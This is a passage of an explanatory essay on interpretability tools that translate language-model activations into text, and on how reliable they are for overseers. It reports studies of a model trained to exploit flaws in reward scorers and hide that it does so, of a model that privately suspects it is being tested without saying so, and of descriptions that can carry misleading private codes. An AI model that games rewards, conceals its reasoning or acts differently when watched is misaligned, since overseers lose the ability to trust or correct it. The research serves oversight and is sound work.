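The reporter's 72% on countries is doubtful evidence of translation, because the reporter was apparently guessing from the names. When Li and colleagues gave it activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers agreed better with the original facts, which that target had never learnt, than with the shuffled ones. The reporter's lead over the text-only model is also partly due to its answers being shorter, since only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted.

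A reporter that recovers the text from the activations and answers from its own knowledge is close to ARC's human simulator, except that it reports what a model with broad knowledge would conclude from the text rather than what a person would conclude from the footage. In the example of Mohammad Aziz of Pakistan, a translator and a simulator would give the same answer, as they would in ARC's scenario on a night when nobody tampers with the camera.

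A reporter can also attribute its own knowledge to the target. Li and colleagues trained a reporter on facts about fantasy people and used it on a target that had no information about them. A faithful reporter would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the correct facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these matches may be due to chance, but even the list of possible answers came from the reporter, not the target.

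These experiments used small models and a reporter trained only on LatentQA data, so they don't show that every reporter fails. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts. Their reporters for open models named the correct attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without reporter training. A reporter for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. More varied training seems to let reporters recover some privileged information. The low scores may partly reflect weaknesses in the target models, which answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

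*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists text recovery among the reasons these reporters are still hard to evaluate. It proposes using better conversational training data, activations from several layers at once, and text written by the target model.

An overseer might prefer to use a different, trusted model as the reporter. When Li and colleagues used Ministral to read Llama's activations, Ministral's accuracy on the six kinds of fact was between 0% and 20%, whereas a Llama reporter scored between 41% and 84%. For a text that described paella as characteristic of the Balearic Islands, the Ministral reporter gave the dish's country of origin as Japan. Li and colleagues say better training might fix this. For now, the most accurate reporter for a model is usually a copy of that model, but a copy's own knowledge is also the hardest to separate from the target's.

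### Looking for truth by its consistency

LatentQA needs questions with known answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to find out what a model takes to be true without using any. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question they wrote both statements, and trained a probe to give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

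$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. The hope was that truth would be the main thing in the activations that behaves this way.

Many properties besides truth also flip when a statement is negated. Suppose a model represents what Bob, the error-prone persona in the quirky models, would say about each sum. Bob rejects the negation of every sum he accepts, so a probe for his opinion has just as low a loss as a probe for the truth. The same is true of a human simulator, because people's beliefs are mostly consistent too.

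In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary properties can satisfy the consistency test. The test can therefore rule out an incoherent reporter but can't distinguish between coherent ones. In their experiments, the search sometimes found a random word they had added to the prompt, or an opinion someone in the prompt had expressed, instead of the truth.

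### Descriptions that a second model can turn back into activations

A natural language autoencoder also trains without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the target. One copy, the describer, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and tries to recover $h$. Training minimises the average squared error,

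$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - R(z)\big\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. Suppose the true vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If one description leads to $(0.6, 0.7)$ and another to $(0.8, 0.6)$, the errors are 0.01 and 0.08, and training makes the describer more likely to write descriptions like the first. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether its sentences are true.

The training data is mostly text of the kind that language models learn from. Without preparation, the describer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that stopped at random points and asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage ended. They then trained both copies on the results. The describer therefore first learns one AI model's guesses about what another is processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this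 introduces unknown biases.

The reconstructions scored 0.3–0.4 after the preparation and 0.6–0.8 after further training, on the scale that McGrath and colleagues used for their AlphaZero probes, where 1 is perfect. A penalty on the describer helped keep its English readable.

The best evidence for the descriptions comes from cases where the researchers could check them independently. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in descriptions of the activations well before the reply began, and in one conversation even before the user had mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they later found some with a prompt translated into English and a response left in the original language. The describer couldn't have produced this lead just by restating the prompt.

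They also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 normally completed a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". However, putting the word "mouse" into a description might simply make the model more likely to say it.

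Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt offered the model a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, even though the edit didn't mention any number. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

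### What the model suspects but doesn't write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They flagged a response if the description for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. This method flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and the two flagged sessions were both conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic generally lowered the rate, as we would expect if the descriptions tracked a real suspicion.

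On one evaluation, though, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. Sampling 50 tokens from a long response can easily miss the relevant passage, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. If the descriptions show no suspicion, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and a reporter being able to state it. Gaps are harder to avoid in long texts because each description takes about 500 tokens to write, which makes describing every token impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

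In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model's developers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of errors in the systems that score AI responses, then trained it to exploit those errors and hide that it was doing so. Agents with access to the descriptions identified the cause without seeing the training data, sometimes because a description named the fictional study. But the describer was a copy of this model, so the name could have come from its weights rather than from the activation it was describing. Li and colleagues warn about this problem. The investigator still learns something true about the model, but not necessarily what the model was representing at that moment.

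### When a good score proves little

Many statements in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description included a historical source that the text didn't mention. Broad claims about the topic were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same as the reconstructions improved.

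These errors are easy to catch because anyone can read the passage, but a claim about what the model believes can't be checked this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that says a baking recipe is about dogs. The post calls this implausible but not false, because nobody can rule out that it reflects something in the computation.

The description could also be a private code. Suppose the describer writes "dogs" whenever an activation represents rising dough, and the reconstructor learns to turn "dogs" back into dough. The reconstruction would score very well, but the description would mislead the reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French, and found that the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes hidden in word order or odd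 phrasing, but weaker evidence against a code like "dogs", since the French word *chiens* would work just as well. They also found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the false claims carry less of the information, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual errors.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) built an artificial setting where the right description was known exactly. Describers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. It is uncertain whether this happens as much in a large language model, but the result shows that standard training can produce this kind of false wording.

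A description can also identify an activation without explaining it, as a passport number identifies a person. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system by Slava Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than this system did. Chalnev concluded that the identification rate mostly confirmed the cycle was working, "not that the descriptions are good".

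*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses harder questions. In one test, the target reads English essays by writers with different native languages, and the description has to reveal which of nine languages is the writer's own. The researchers also ask the target directly, with 32 different wordings, to check whether the description reveals anything the target wouldn't have said if asked.

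### Why a more powerful translator can prove less

A good score is harder to interpret when the translator is more powerful. Suppose a network has 100 possible inputs, each a pair of numbers, and produces a different activation vector for each. If the translator can be any function, it can store a table of the 100 vectors with the correct sum beside each. It will then give the correct sum every time, even if the network never adds the numbers. A linear probe usually can't do this, so its success is more informative.

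Changing the activations and watching the output is normally a stronger test, but an unrestricted translator can pass that too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers maps between a network's activations and the variables of an algorithm. A map passes if changing a variable through it has the same effect on the network's output as on the algorithm's. The paper proves that, under reasonable assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map passes. In one experiment, maps got a perfect score on language models whose weights were still random, even though the models couldn't do the task, which was to work out who received something in a sentence.

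A reporter with eight billion weights is far more flexible than a linear probe, though not completely unrestricted. It also has its own knowledge of the world, which it could use to guess where Mohammad Aziz comes from, while a linear probe has no such knowledge. The comparisons that made the AlphaZero probes informative are therefore even more important here. Researchers can run the same reporter on a target that lacks the knowledge, as Li and colleagues did, and count only the improvement over that baseline as evidence of translation.

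Using only simple translators would avoid some of these errors but cause others. A linear map can miss a concept that has a short non-linear formula, such as temperature in terms of the velocities of atoms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their describer might find information that linear methods can't. Researchers could use the describer to suggest what a model represents, then check the suggestion with a more restricted method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a case in which a calculator returned 492 but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

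### Which representations a model can report

Some information in a model may be impossible for any reporter of this kind to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, studies which information can be verbalized and which can't. The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which a small amount of information enters a workspace, where it becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing happens outside that workspace.

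Their method, the Jacobian lens, needs no second language model. It measures how a small change in an intermediate layer affects what the model will say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which averages the effect of the activations at position $t$ on the final layer at the same or any later position $t'$, over 1,000 prompts. If $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word, $W_U J_\ell h_\ell$ gives a score for each word at layer $\ell$, apart from a rescaling step. A high score for "spider" means that activations like these tend to make the model say "spider" at some point, even if it doesn't do so in this text.

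The lens gives every word in the model's vocabulary its own concept vector. To test these vectors, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. Just before it answered, "soccer" scored highly. When they replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

Next they built concept vectors differently, from the model's activations when it was asked about each concept. They split each vector into a part that a few of the lens's word vectors could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

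The same vectors affect reasoning that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents "spider" in its middle layers and answers 8. Replacing the spider vector with the ant vector changes the answer to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at an earlier layer than swaps of the answers themselves, so the spider vector wasn't just encoding the number 8.

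### What lies outside

Much of what a model does doesn't depend on these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish vector for the French one. When asked to name the language, the model identified it as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Its report and its behaviour depended on different representations of the same fact, so changing the one behind the report could make the report false without affecting the behaviour, even without training the model to deceive.

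In another experiment, the model had to continue a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines in the right places, which requires keeping track of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. When they swapped the vectors representing numbers in the forties with those representing numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to 65, but the model still broke its lines in the same places. So the model represented the count in a reportable form only when a question required it. An overseer who had no reason to ask about line lengths would have seen no sign of the count in the lens.

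At any one point, about 25 of the word vectors are active, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random vectors would explain. Another analysis suggests that the rest consists largely of grammar and bookkeeping, so it doesn't necessarily represent alien concepts. Removing the ten most active word vectors throughout the middle layers barely changed the model's performance on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text is positive, but it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero.

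Each vector belongs to a token in the model's vocabulary, so the basic version of the lens has no entry for an idea that takes several tokens to express, or for one that people have never named. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases and say that the lens captures the reportable representations only approximately. Its output is also mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. An unfamiliar concept would at best appear as a group of related words, and such a group can mislead even when the concept is familiar. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", and someone who saw only that list could reasonably conclude that the model was thinking about the sea.
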